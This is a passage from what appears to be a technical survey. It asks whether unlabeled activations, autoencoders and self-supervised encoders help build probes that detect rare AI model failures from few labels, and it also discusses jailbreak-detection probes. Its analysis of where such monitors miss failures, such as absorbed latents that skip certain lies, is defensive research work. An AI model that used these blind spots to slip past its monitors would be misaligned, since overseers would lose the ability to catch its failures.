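In *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?*, Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues (2019) use a stricter test. They count unlabeled data as helpful only if it makes the worst-case excess error fall at a faster rate in the number of labels ℓ, for example as 1/ℓ where supervised learning gives 1/√ℓ. The set of problems must stay fixed, and the size of the unlabeled pool must be a fixed function of ℓ.

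Under these rules, unlabeled data can't make an unlearnable problem learnable. If a semi-supervised method succeeds with ℓ labeled and u unlabeled records, a supervised learner with ℓ + u labeled records can discard u of the labels and run the same method. The unlimited gap that Darnstädt and colleagues found doesn't contradict this argument, because the number of unlabeled records the semi-supervised method needs grows without bound as the strings get longer. The argument is of little practical use to a monitoring team, however, since the supervised learner might need a million labels to match ten labels and a million unlabeled records.

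A second theorem shows that the rate stays at 1/√ℓ, even for a learner that knows the distribution, if labels are unconstrained on even a small part of the input space and the distribution meets a mild condition. The data in that part could lean slightly toward "failure" or slightly toward "normal", and the learner can only find out which from labels there.

Göpfert and colleagues use an example to show how an assumption that links labels to the distribution can still fail. Suppose traffic contains only two kinds of record, and the team knows that the more common kind is mostly normal and the other mostly failures. Counting unlabeled records can then replace labeling. But if the shares are 50.1% and 49.9%, it takes about 680,000 records to be 95% sure which kind is more common, and for any number of records, the shares can be too close to tell apart reliably. The harm from a wrong guess doesn't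 shrink as the shares approach each other, so the worst-case rate stays at 1/√ℓ.

The rate does improve if the error added by a mistaken count shrinks too. In a modified example from Göpfert and colleagues, a kind that makes up 60% of records carries its majority label 60% of the time, and a kind that makes up 51% carries it 51% of the time. A mistaken count therefore adds little error when it is likely. The excess error falls as 1/√(ℓ + u), so a pool of ℓ² unlabeled records gives a rate of 1/ℓ. Göpfert and colleagues also combined this problem with an ordinary one to build a case in which unlabeled data improves the rate from 1/√ℓ to 1/ℓ, but a larger pool cannot improve it further. They describe their examples as artificial and leave open whether such conditions arise naturally.

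They also object to some of the favorable results from Singh and colleagues and from Azizyan and colleagues, because the set of problems in those comparisons changes with the sample sizes. At every sample size, the set includes problems that can be solved with an unlabeled pool of just that size but not with the few labels alone. The objection is fair for questions about rates, but it matters less to a team with ten labels, which would benefit from an advantage even if it disappeared at ten thousand.

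### Savings that unlabeled data can certify

A learner designed for one distribution may do badly on another that looks the same in any sample of realistic size. Dughmi and Pour (2026), in *Relatively Smart II*, therefore ask how well a learner can do compared with guarantees that unlabeled data can support. They pair each specialized learner with a certifier, which estimates the learner's error from unlabeled records. On every possible distribution, the average estimate must be at least as high as the true error. A certifier that relied on a favorable pattern the sample could not confirm would, on average, underestimate the error on some distribution.

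Suppose a specialized learner has a certifiable error guarantee with m labels. Dughmi and Pour proved that any supervised learner that picks a classifier from the class that makes no errors on the labeled records will match that guarantee, up to a constant factor, using on the order of m² labels. In general, no supervised learner can do much better. A semi-supervised learner needs only m labels, plus on the order of m² unlabeled records. If m is 10, and ignoring constants, the semi-supervised learner needs 10 labels and 100 unlabeled records, while the supervised learner needs 100 labels. This advantage requires no assumption connecting the labels to the distribution, although it still assumes that some classifier in the class is perfect.

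The method pools the labeled records, the unlabeled records and the record to be classified, then applies the best possible learner for a world that contains only those records. Finding that learner is generally infeasible. Dughmi and Pour considered algorithms that can access the class of classifiers only through queries that return the classifier with the fewest mistakes on a given labeled dataset. They proved that any such algorithm must use either close to m² labels or more than polynomially many queries, even if it is given the distribution. The proof uses a specially built class, in which one unusual classifier is hard to find among many that give nearly every record the same label, so it does not rule out a faster method for linear probes.

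### What labels add when the clusters are real

Țifrea, Yüce and colleagues (2023), in *Can semi-supervised learning use all the data effectively?*, studied a case where the unlabeled data is informative. The two classes are equally common round bell curves with standard deviation 1 in d dimensions, centered at opposite points a distance s from the origin. They proved that the best possible excess error is, up to constants and as long as it is small,

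e^(−s²/2) · d / (s·n + s³·m)

with n labeled and m unlabeled records. One label is thus worth 1/s² unlabeled records. At s = 0.5, where even the best classifier is wrong 31% of the time, a label is worth four.

The sum in the denominator is at most twice its larger term, so using both kinds of data improves on the better of two simpler methods by at most a constant factor. One learns from the labels alone, and the other finds the two clusters from unlabeled data and uses the labels only to name them. In experiments, Țifrea and colleagues found that self-training and a combination of the two methods could still beat both. A result about rates doesn't show such gains because it leaves out constant factors.

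With a handful of labels and a billion unlabeled records, the unlabeled term dominates. But the theorem assumes enough labels to tell reliably which cluster is which. That takes on the order of (log m)/s² labels, where m is the number of unlabeled records, or about 80 labels for s = 0.5 and a billion records. The theorem also assumes that the data contains only two clusters, failures and normal records, of equal size.

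### How a wrong model turns more data into more error

Cozman, Cohen and Cirelo, in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models and Bayesian Networks*, explain what happens when the clusters are not what the model assumes. They study generative classifiers, which model how each class produces its data and choose the parameters θ that make the observed data most probable. If a share λ of the records has labels, then in large samples the fitted θ maximizes

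λ · E[log p(x, y | θ)] + (1 − λ) · E[log p(x | θ)]

where x is the record and y its label. The λ term rewards a good account of records together with their labels. The other term rewards a good account of the records alone.

If the model is correct, both terms have their maximum at the true parameters, so adding unlabeled records helps by reducing random variation. If the model is wrong, the two maxima can differ, and adding unlabeled records lowers λ and moves the fit toward the best description of the records without their labels. If that description classifies worse than a fit to the labeled records alone, a large enough unlabeled pool will raise the error, although the first additions may leave it unchanged or lower it. Collecting more unlabeled records can't fix this, because they reduce random variation but not bias.

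Even a small wrong assumption can make unlabeled data harmful. In one example, a classifier assumes that two measurements are independent within each class, but in one class they are correlated. With labeled data alone, the classifier estimates the proportion of the two classes correctly. Adding unlabeled data shifts this estimate away from the true value, because the shift compensates for the missing correlation, and the boundary moves further from the best position.

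Cozman and colleagues saw the same effect in real data. On a census dataset, adding unlabeled records could improve a simple classifier when it had 30 labels but made it worse when it had more. On a space shuttle dataset with 100 labeled and 43,400 unlabeled records, the error rose steadily as they shifted weight from the labeled to the unlabeled data.

Methods that don't fully model the data can fail too. Ben-David et al. consider a learner that places its boundary where the data is thinnest. In one example, the two classes are equally common bell curves with means 0 and 4 and standard deviations 1 and 2. A threshold at the thinnest point misclassifies 10.7% of cases, compared with 8.5% for the best threshold. (The paper's figures of 0.21 and 0.17 are the sums of the two classes' error rates.) If the means are 0 and 2 and both standard deviations are 1, the curves merge into a single hump,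 and the best threshold is at its peak, where the data is densest. Both examples satisfy an informal version of the cluster assumption, since each class is a single clump.

### A mixture that follows topic

A small example shows how this could affect a monitor. Suppose each record has only two numbers. The first depends on topic, with mean +3 for coding and −3 for medicine. The second depends on behavior, with mean +1 for failures and −1 for normal records. Each number varies around its mean with standard deviation 1. Half the records are about coding and half are about medicine, and half of the records on each topic are failures. The best classifier predicts failure when the second number is positive, and it is wrong 16% of the time.

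The team assumes two round clusters of equal size, one for failures and one for normal records, centered at opposite points. This is wrong, since there are four clusters, one for each combination of topic and behavior. Maximizing the expression from Cozman and colleagues for different values of λ gives:

| Labeled share of the data (λ) | Center of the "failure" cluster (topic, behavior) | Error |
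|---|---|---|
| 100% | (0, 1) | 16% |
| 78% | (0, 1) | 16% |
| 75% | (0.56, 0.88) | 39% |
| 50% | (1.49, 0.51) | 49.7% |
| Close to 0% | (3, 0) | 50% |

(By symmetry, the topic coordinate could equally be negative.) The fit separates failures from normal records when at least 78% of the data is labeled. Below that, the boundary begins to shift toward separating records by topic. When half the data is unlabeled, the classifier does barely better than chance because it has learned to distinguish coding from medicine, the difference that accounts for most of the variation.

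Giving labeled records extra weight could counter the harm, but with ten labels and a million unlabeled records, each label would need about 350,000 times the weight of an unlabeled record to bring λ back to 78%. At that weight, the pool contributes nothing to the boundary. A model with four clusters would remove the harm, but the team would have to know that four was right and have a label for each cluster. The problem would be worse if failures were rare, because deleting them all from the pool would then hardly change the two fitted clusters.

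The example unrealistically has only two dimensions, which lets the labels alone find a good boundary. Suppose each record instead has 4,096 numbers, one for topic, one for behavior and the rest pure noise with standard deviation 1. With five labels of each kind, a classifier that uses the difference between the average failure and the average normal record would have an error of about 48%, because small chance differences in thousands of irrelevant numbers together outweigh the real one. Unlabeled data could then raise the error by only about two points, to the level of guessing. Cozman and colleagues consistently found that problems with many features and few labels tended to benefit from unlabeled data, since the reduction in random variation can outweigh the added bias. Monitoring teams also have many features and few labels, so unlabeled data won't necessarily do harm even if their model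 is wrong.

However, they deliberately left out two kinds of error that a monitoring team should expect. In the first, the labeled records come from a different distribution than the pool, as happens when staff provoke failures on purpose. In the second, the pool contains classes that are missing from the labels, such as a new kind of failure.

### Are worst cases relevant to a monitor?

One can object that real activations don't resemble the distributions in these proofs. The threshold theorem considers the hardest cutoff for each distribution, and Golovnev and colleagues let every pattern of labels be equally likely, but a model's failures aren't chosen to make learning hard. Singh and colleagues proved that unlabeled data helps substantially in large classes of problems, and experiments by Țifrea and colleagues show gains where the worst-case rates allow none.

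A lower bound can't show that unlabeled activations are useless for a given monitor, but that doesn't mean typical cases favor unlabeled data. Dughmi and Pour describe an earlier result by Darnstädt and Simon, in which a single supervised learner comes close to the best specialized learner on most distributions, where "most" is measured by a known prior. Supervised learning can therefore do nearly as well as learning that also uses unlabeled data, in both ordinary and contrived cases.

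The proofs show that unlabeled data can greatly reduce the number of labels needed only when some favorable assumption about the data holds. A team that expects ten labels to work as well as thousands must say which assumption holds for its activations, such as separate clusters or smooth change along a manifold, and give evidence for it. Ben-David et al. complain that the usual assumptions come with no reliable way to check them on a given problem.

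According to Mey and Loog, Schölkopf and colleagues argued in 2012 that if the input causes the label, the distribution of inputs contains no information about how labels depend on inputs, but it can if the label causes the input. A model's activations cause its next action, and that action makes the record a failure, so by this argument unlabeled activations from before the failure shouldn't help a monitor. Activations from later in the same run are more promising because they are partly effects of the failure. The argument assumes that the cause is independent of the mechanism linking it to the effect. That is doubtful for a neural network, because the same training shapes both the activations and what the model does with them.

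A direct check is to compare detectors trained with and without the unlabeled pool. Cozman and colleagues suggest treating a drop in performance when the pool is added as a sign that the model's assumptions are wrong. With ten held-out failures, though, this comparison can detect only a large difference. A two-sided sign test counts only the failures on which the two detectors disagree. Even if one detector catches every failure the other does, it has to catch at least six more of the ten for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

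## What self-supervised training keeps and what it discards

An encoder that takes only activations as input cannot add information about failure. Any detector on the encoding f(x) is also a detector on the activation x, because f(x) can be computed from x. So with unlimited labels and no restriction on the classifier, the best detector on the encoding never has higher recall, at any false-positive rate, than the best detector on the raw activations. The encoding loses no information about failure if f(x) determines η(x), the probability of failure given x.

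An encoder can change how easily a simple probe finds the information. Suppose a record is a failure exactly when two of its numbers have the same sign. If each number is equally likely to be positive or negative, a linear probe on the raw numbers does no better than guessing, however many labels it has. An encoder that outputs the product of the two numbers lets a probe separate failures from other records with a single threshold. A linear encoder can't do this, because a linear probe on its output is also a linear probe on the raw activations. At most, it can reduce the number of labels the probe needs.

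### Ten labeled failures in 4,096 dimensions

Suppose normal activations vary around a known mean with standard deviation 1 in each of 4,096 independent dimensions. A failure shifts the activation by a distance s along one fixed direction and changes nothing else. The team doesn't know the direction, so it builds a difference-of-means probe from ten labeled failures. The probe's weight vector w is the average of the ten failure activations minus the normal mean.

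With k dimensions and n labeled failures, w equals the true shift plus an error with variance 1/n in each dimension, so its squared length is about s² + k/n. The scores of both groups have a standard deviation equal to the length of w, and failures score about s² higher on average. In standard deviations, the gap between the groups is

s² / √(s² + k/n)

For s = 3, this is 9/√418.6, or 0.44. A 1% false-positive rate puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the normal average. The monitor therefore flags only the 3% of failures that score at least 1.89 standard deviations above the average failure.

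Now suppose an encoder reduces each activation to 20 dimensions before the team builds the probe. The result depends on whether those 20 include the failure direction:

| Size of the shift (standard deviations) | Recall on all 4,096 dimensions | Recall on 20 that keep the direction | Recall on 20 that drop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 65% | 1% |
| 5 | 13% | 99% | 1% |
| 10 | 98% | Over 99.9% | 1% |

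(All figures are for ten labeled failures and a 1% false-positive rate, unless stated otherwise.) When the shift is 3, an encoder that keeps the direction helps a lot. It gives 65% recall, and a probe on the raw activations would need 2,048 labeled failures to match that, because the gap depends on k and n only through k/n. Knowing the direction exactly would still give only 75% recall, because the two groups overlap. If the encoder drops the direction, failures look exactly like normal records, and no number of labels brings recall above the false-positive rate. When the shift is 10, the raw activations already give 98% recall, so no reduction is needed.

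Partial loss is costly too. If the 20 dimensions retained half of the 3-unit shift, recall would fall from 65% to 11%.

### Reconstruction error favors what is common and large

Principal component analysis (PCA), the simplest encoder, keeps the directions along which the unlabeled activations vary most. This is the same as choosing the k directions that allow the most accurate linear reconstruction. Suppose a feature appears in a share p of activations and, when present, adds a vector of length a in a direction that no other feature uses. An encoder that drops it can do no better than fill in its average, pa, which costs an average squared error of

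p(1 − p)a²

How much a rare feature matters to the reconstruction is almost exactly proportional to its frequency times its squared size. A failure present in 1 in 10,000 activations has to be ten times as large as a feature present in 1 in 100 to matter as much. Frequency here is measured across activations, not runs. If 1 in 10,000 runs is a failure and the failure shows on 1% of that run's tokens, it appears in one activation in a million.

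In the worked example, a shift of 3 at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 raises the variance along the failure direction from 1 to 1.0009. Every other direction has a variance of 1, so with infinite data PCA would rank the failure direction first, by less than 0.1%. With a million records, sampling noise hides this difference, because chance alone makes some direction appear to have a variance of about 1.13. By a standard result on random matrices, the leading component starts to line up with the failure direction only above about 5 billion records (the number of dimensions divided by the square of the added variance). With fewer records, the 20 components that PCA keeps are effectively random and retain on average 0.5% of the squared shift, which gives a recall of about 1.1%.

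For a shift of 10, the added variance is 1%, and PCA can begin to find the direction with about 41 million records, but the team didn't need PCA in that case.

Equal variance in every direction is a favorable assumption. In real activations, some directions vary far more than others because of differences in things like topic and language, and PCA ranks directions mainly by this ordinary variation. A failure direction is among the top 20 only if normal records already vary a lot along it. Rescaling every direction to the same variance removes this disadvantage but recreates the worked example, in which nothing distinguishes the failure direction from the others.

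### Which features get a latent

A sparse autoencoder can represent thousands of features that PCA would drop, but its number of latents is still limited. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a choice of how many latents to spend on each feature. If feature i appears in a share pᵢ of activations and its loss with nᵢ latents is Lᵢ(nᵢ), training minimizes

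Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ)

for a fixed total number of latents. Take features that are simply present or absent and have size 1. Without a latent, a feature costs 1 whenever it is present. With one, it costs only the sparsity penalty λ. A latent therefore saves pᵢ(1 − λ), and an autoencoder with N latents does best by giving one to each of the N most common features. Whether a rare failure gets a latent depends on how many harmless features are more common, and a larger dictionary reaches further down the list.

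A larger dictionary may also spend its new latents on features it already has. Some features are not on-or-off but vary continuously, such as a position on a circle. Michaud and colleagues trained small autoencoders on points from a circle and found that adding latents kept lowering the loss, as each latent covered a shorter arc. Suppose that the loss on every feature falls as n^(−β) and that the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^(−(1+α)). The best allocation gives feature i a number of latents proportional to i^(−(1+α)/(1+β)). When β is below α, the most common features take a fixed share of the dictionary however large it gets, and the number of features with at least one latent grows only as

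N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, a dictionary ten times as large covers only 6.3 times as many features. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a single continuous feature took up so many latents that a dictionary with 100 million of them represented only 3 million features.

Nobody has measured α or β for a language model, so it is unclear whether real autoencoders behave this way. When the points varied in distance from the center as well as in angle, the loss stopped improving after a few latents. If real features have that shape, the problem may not arise. The model also assumes that different features occupy perpendicular directions and never share a latent, and neither assumption holds in practice.

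In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested what happens when features do overlap. They generated artificial activations from 16,384 known features packed into 768 dimensions, then trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents. They scored each latent as a detector for the feature it matched best, using F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cases caught. The best type of autoencoder averaged about 0.88. Linear probes trained on the true labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained the information but the autoencoders represented it imperfectly. They set the rarest features to appear in 1 in 2,000 activations, five times as often as a failure that occurs in 1 in 10,000.

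Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute part of the gap to dictionaries with fewer latents than there are features. Squared error then favors latents that mix several features, especially ones that often occur together. A failure without its own latent may therefore be partly represented in the latents for features that accompany it. A probe could use those latents, but it would also respond to harmless cases where the same features occur without the failure. The type of autoencoder with the most accurate reconstructions was among the worst at recovering the true features, so reconstruction error is a poor guide to whether a dictionary has captured them.

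Even a common concept can have a latent that fails to activate on some of its cases. This happens in feature absorption, where other latents come to represent part of the concept. Suppose "lying" and "lying about a test result" are both features, and the second never appears without the first. If each had its own latent, a lie about a test result would activate both. A single latent for the combination reconstructs the activation equally well with one active latent instead of two, so training favors it because it lowers the sparsity penalty. The general "lying" latent then activates on every lie except those about test results. A team that chose this latent as its detector after seeing ten lies on other subjects would miss every lie about a test result.

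More training data doesn't reliably help. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on 5 million to 500 million activations from three language models. Those trained on less data often showed less absorption than those trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to its final quality at 25 million activations, but the latents took much longer to stabilize. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the latents learned from 5 million activations closely matched a latent in the 500-million version, and 29% did at 50 million. If a team's detector relies on a particular latent, good reconstruction doesn't show that retraining would produce that latent again.

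Ghosh and colleagues also tried choosing the training activations for variety, repeatedly adding the one farthest from those already selected. This changes how often each feature appears in the training data, so it could give rare features more weight. On Gemma-2-2B, this method raised the average length of the selected activations by 19 to 29%. Across all models, automatic descriptions of the latents became more accurate in 79% of comparisons, while reconstruction got worse. The researchers didn't measure whether rare features were more likely to get a latent, and activations can be far from the rest for reasons unrelated to failure.

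A team can guard against a missing latent by giving the probe the raw activations alongside the latents. This restores the lost information, but it also brings back the 4,096 dimensions that made ten labels insufficient.

### Diffusion models keep more but single out less

A diffusion model of activations has to predict a value for every dimension of its input, so it can't drop the directions that vary least. The noise it adds removes some information, but not much at low noise levels. In the worked example, a shift of 3 standard deviations becomes 2.98 at a mixing level of t = 0.1 and 2.12 at t = 0.5.

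Representing a rare failure as distinct still barely lowers the training loss. Suppose a model predicts normal activations perfectly and treats failures as normal. Averaged over all mixing levels, its squared error is about 6,434 on a normal record and about 7 higher on a failure. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, learning about the failures could lower the average loss by at most 0.0007. The benefit is again proportional to the failure's frequency times its squared size.

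Luo and colleagues found that the loss of their diffusion models fell smoothly as compute increased and predicted how well single internal units detected 113 concepts, such as whether an athlete plays baseball. This is good evidence that loss tracks the detection of concepts that appear often in web text. For a rare failure, the loss would be nearly the same whether or not any unit represented it, so no one could see the difference in a training curve.

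The diffusion model made concepts easier to find in activations from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but it added no information about them. Its best single unit had an average AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for the best single number in the raw activation. When probes could use every feature, they scored 0.94 on both the diffusion model's features and the raw activations. A sparse autoencoder's latents scored 0.90 in the same test, which suggests that they had lost some information.

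The diffusion model provided 98,304 units for an activation of 4,096 numbers. A few labels are enough only if one unit, or a small group, isolates the failure and the labels can identify that unit or group among the others.

### Predicting one part of a record from another

Some theorems guarantee that few labels suffice on a learned representation, but they concern other training tasks. *Predicting What You Already Know Helps* (Lee, Lei and colleagues, 2020) analyzes an encoder that predicts one part of the input, X₂, from another part, X₁. For a monitor, X₁ could be the activations from the first half of a run and X₂ those from the second half. The paper's main assumption is that X₁ and X₂ are independent given the label.

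Under that assumption the best prediction has a very simple form. Let μ₁ be the average second half of a failure and μ₀ that of a normal run. Given the first half x₁, the best prediction is

(1 − η(x₁))μ₀ + η(x₁)μ₁

Every prediction lies on the line between μ₀ and μ₁, at a position given by η(x₁), the probability of failure given the first half. If μ₀ and μ₁ differ, the encoder has learned to estimate this probability without labels. A linear probe then only has to learn to read a position on the line. Lee and colleagues proved that the number of labels needed is on the order of the number of classes, here two, rather than the number of input dimensions.

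Real runs badly violate the assumption. The first half of a coding session shows the programming language, task and tools, which help predict the second half whether or not the run fails. Lee and colleagues therefore allow a hidden variable, such as topic, and require the two halves to be nearly independent once both label and topic are known. The number of labeled examples needed then grows with the number of label-topic combinations. With two labels and 100 topics, that is about 200 examples, before constant factors.

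The guarantee is even weaker when failures are rare. It allows for an encoder that has learned the prediction task imperfectly, as measured by average squared error. An encoder that always predicts μ₀, and so ignores failures completely, exceeds the minimum average error by at most π‖μ₁ − μ₀‖², which is again frequency (the base rate π) times squared size. The guarantee also concerns average error, which is tiny for rare failures even if a predictor always answers "normal".

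For text, Lee and colleagues show that their conditions hold in a standard model of documents, in which the words are independent once the mix of topics is fixed. The number of labels needed is then proportional to the number of topics. But the guarantee covers only labels that depend linearly on the topic mix, so it would apply to finding conversations about chemistry but not to detecting lies in those conversations.

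The theorem also does not cover the encoders that teams usually train on activations. An autoencoder predicts an activation from itself, so the two parts are identical, and knowing the label does not make them independent.

### Contrastive learning and isolated groups

Contrastive learning doesn't reconstruct anything. It makes two altered copies, or views, of each record, for example by adding random noise, and trains an encoder to give views of the same record similar encodings and views of different records dissimilar ones. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, analyze the loss

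−2 E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²]

where x and x⁺ are views of one record and x⁻ is a view of another, drawn at random. They picture all possible views as points in a network, with a link between two views if they could come from the same record. Groups of similar records form densely linked clusters. Minimizing the loss finds the leading eigenvectors of this network's link matrix, as in spectral clustering, a method that divides a network where it has the fewest links.

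Rare groups affect this loss very differently from how they affect reconstruction error. Suppose failures are a share π of the records and have no links to other records. The encoder can devote one output to them, equal to 1/√π on failures and 0 elsewhere. The first term of the loss changes by −2 · π · (1/π) = −2 and the second by π² · (1/π)² = 1, so the total falls by 1 whatever the value of π. Giving perfectly isolated failures their own dimension therefore lowers the loss as much when they are rare as when they make up half the traffic.

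That holds only in ideal conditions. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the output must reach 100 on failures, which rules out the common practice of scaling every encoding to the same length. Failures must also have almost no links to normal records, but in the worked example, a shift of 3 standard deviations leaves the two groups overlapping. The encoder also needs a dimension for every other isolated group. HaoChen and colleagues require more than twice as many dimensions as clusters, and a number of labels proportional to the number of dimensions. If traffic divided into 2,000 clusters, the encoding would need over 4,000 dimensions, about as many as the raw activation.

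They guarantee that a linear probe's error is at most about α/ρ², ignoring logarithmic factors. Here α is the error of the best classifier that sees only one view, and ρ < 1 measures how well linked each cluster is internally. When failures are rare, this bound too can be very small even if the probe misses every failure.

Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, object that views of different records often don't overlap. In a test on images, a neural network identified which of 5,000 pictures a view came from with over 99.5% accuracy. Without overlap, the network of views has no links between records, and nothing in the loss favors grouping one record with another. Saunshi and colleagues proved that in this case, shuffling which record gets which encoding can turn any encoder into one whose loss is no higher but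 whose encodings are nearly useless for predicting the label.

They illustrate this with strings of bits whose label depends on the first few bits, while the views alter only the rest. Two encoders reach the same minimal loss of 4.939, but a probe is 100% accurate on one and 50% accurate on the other. A linear encoder can't get its loss below 5.134, yet a probe on it is 99.5% accurate. A neural network trained in the usual way has a lower loss than the linear encoder, but a probe on it is only 74% accurate. The restriction to linear functions made the linear encoder's output useful. This is an example of inductive bias, the tendency of a model or training method to favor some solutions over others.

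Activations would probably have the same problem. In the worked example, two normal records typically lie about 90 standard deviations apart, because small differences add up over 4,096 dimensions. Views made with noise as large as the natural variation would still be easy to trace to their records. HaoChen and colleagues' network includes every activation that could occur, not just the recorded ones, so chains of close neighbors may connect records that look isolated in a sample. But the encoder would then have to generalize correctly between the recorded activations, which again depends on its inductive bias.

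Later results also show that the encoder's design determines which groups it preserves. HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, proved that an encoder of limited capacity can recover the groupings that suit its architecture and ignore many others. The encoder then doesn't need a dimension for every cluster, which helps a monitor if the failure is a grouping that suits the encoder but hurts it otherwise. According to *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026), when training data isn't diverse enough, the contrastive loss fails to recover the underlying structure however much data there is, unless the encoder's design supplies the missing constraints. A team therefore can't count on a larger pool of unlabeled activations to correct an encoder that groups records by the wrong property.

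### Self-supervision when some classes are rare

Early experiments on images were more encouraging about rare classes. In *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance*, Liu, HaoChen and colleagues (2021) trained image encoders on balanced datasets and on imbalanced ones of the same size, where the most common class had up to 400 times as many examples as the rarest. Imbalance reduced quality much less in self-supervised encoders than in encoders trained on labels.

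Liu and colleagues propose that self-supervised training can learn a rare class's features from common classes. A supervised encoder needs only the features that distinguish the common classes from each other. A self-supervised encoder also learns other features that vary a lot among the common examples, and some of these may identify the rare class. To test this, they built images from two halves. In five common classes, with 5,000 images each, the left half determined the class and the right half came from a random picture. In five rare classes, with ten images each, the left half was blank and the right half determined the class. Probes on the self-supervised encoder reached 70.1% accuracy on the rare classes, compared with 44.3% for the supervised encoder.

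The common images in this test were chosen to contain the features needed to classify the rare ones. The probes also had 25,000 labeled images of the rare classes, so the test measured whether training preserved those features, not whether a probe could find them from ten labels. In the worked example, normal records vary no more along the failure direction than along any other, so an encoder would learn nothing about that direction from them.

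Normal variation along the failure direction can also hide the failure. If normal records spread smoothly along it with a standard deviation of 5, PCA would be more likely to keep the direction, but a shift of 3 would be only 0.6 standard deviations. Liu and colleagues' theoretical example avoids this problem because the common classes take two widely separated values along the important direction, with little noise around each, and the rare class takes a third. A monitoring team would need a similar pattern, in which some harmless property moves activations far along the failure direction but leaves a gap where the failures lie.

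The finding may be better evidence about the language model than about a second encoder trained on its activations. Language models learn mostly by self-supervision, predicting the next token of ordinary text. If they learn features for rare behavior from common text, the raw activations will contain them, but an autoencoder or PCA can still discard them.

Assran et al. (2022) found that several self-supervised methods for images have a less favorable bias, toward features that divide the data into clusters of equal size. With 1,000 equal clusters, each would hold 0.1% of the records. A failure with a base rate of 1 in 10,000 would fill at most a tenth of one cluster, and normal records would fill the rest.

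Liu and colleagues tried to give rare examples more influence without using labels. They estimated how densely other encodings surrounded each image's encoding, then regularized training more strongly on images in sparse regions. On an imbalanced version of a standard image dataset, accuracy rose from 84.3% to 85.6%, close to the 85.8% they obtained with balanced data. The method depends on the encoder placing rare examples in sparse regions. If it places a failure among common normal records, the failure's estimated density will be high and it will get no extra weight.

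## Experiments comparing learned features with raw activations

An encoder trained on unlabeled activations could let a probe learn from fewer labels, or it could discard information the probe needs. Since 2025, several research groups have tested this by training one probe on raw activations and another on learned features, using the same labels. Most of them used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to learn the features. An SAE probe takes the autoencoder's latents as input, while a raw probe takes the activations themselves. Raw probes usually did as well as SAE probes or better, even with very few labels.

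### 113 tasks and as few as two examples

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as judging whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows from another and whether an athlete plays basketball. They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B and kept the last token's activation from the layer where probes on raw activations did best. For the SAE probes, they used Google DeepMind's released autoencoders for the model, with about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million latents. Like Tyagi and Heimersheim, they used the labels first to select latents, here only 16 or 128, and then to fit a linear classifier to them.

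The experiment measures how much a team would gain by adding SAE probes to its options. The team starts with five methods for raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression after PCA, nearest neighbors, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For each task, it picks the method with the highest AUROC on validation data and records that method's AUROC on test data. It then repeats the process with SAE probes among the options, and the change in test AUROC is the gain from adding them. Trying many SAEs and reporting whichever did best on the test data would exaggerate their value.

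With 1,024 training examples, Kantamneni and colleagues would have picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUROC would have fallen slightly. They found this unsurprising, since a better representation helps little when labels are plentiful. They then made the tasks harder by cutting the training set in steps from 1,024 examples to two and, separately, varying the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Adding SAE probes brought no average gain at any training size or class balance, even though they scored best in validation on up to 40 tasks. The researchers also flipped up to half of the training labels at random. Because this made the validation labels unreliable too, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and again found no average advantage.

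The result for small training sets matters most for monitoring, and an earlier version of the project had suggested the opposite. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) cites that version as showing that SAEs can help with very small datasets or corrupted labels. The two lead researchers, who sign their online summary as Subhash and Josh, call the later results "substantially more negative". By their account, SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the two found a stronger method for raw activations.

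Choosing between methods also takes labels. With ten examples, a validation score is mostly noise, so each extra option is another chance to choose badly, and bad choices on some tasks could cancel out real gains on others. A monitoring team would have the same problem, so the result is a fair estimate of how much SAE probes would help it. It is weaker evidence that latents are no better than raw activations as a representation. The small training sets were also balanced, with about five positives and five negatives in a set of ten, whereas a team with a few confirmed failures could usually add many checked normal records.

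SAE probes appeared to compete better with raw probes when they used every token instead of only the last. A max-pooled SAE probe takes each latent's highest value over all tokens, so it can detect a feature that appears anywhere in the text. On a sample of 60 tasks, max-pooled SAE probes beat last-token raw probes 19.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% for last-token SAE probes. But when Kantamneni and colleagues added an attention probe to the raw probes, which also uses every token, the max-pooled SAE probes won only 8.7% of the time.

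### New jailbreaks, languages and subjects

SAE probes might still have an advantage on unfamiliar data. A probe trained on raw activations can use thousands of small differences between its positive and negative examples, many of them incidental. A probe limited to a few meaningful latents should have fewer sources of error.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea in 2025 on requests for harmful help. Their 4,046 training examples included jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in text designed to stop the model from refusing it, and harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about how many words a dangerous request contains. The 3,850 examples in the shifted test set came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and harmful-looking but harmless prompts that did not appear in training.

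The linear probe on raw activations had an AUROC of 0.999 on the shifted set. The best single SAE latent could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 latents fit it and was nearly perfect on new examples from the training sources, but did distinctly worse on the shifted set. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

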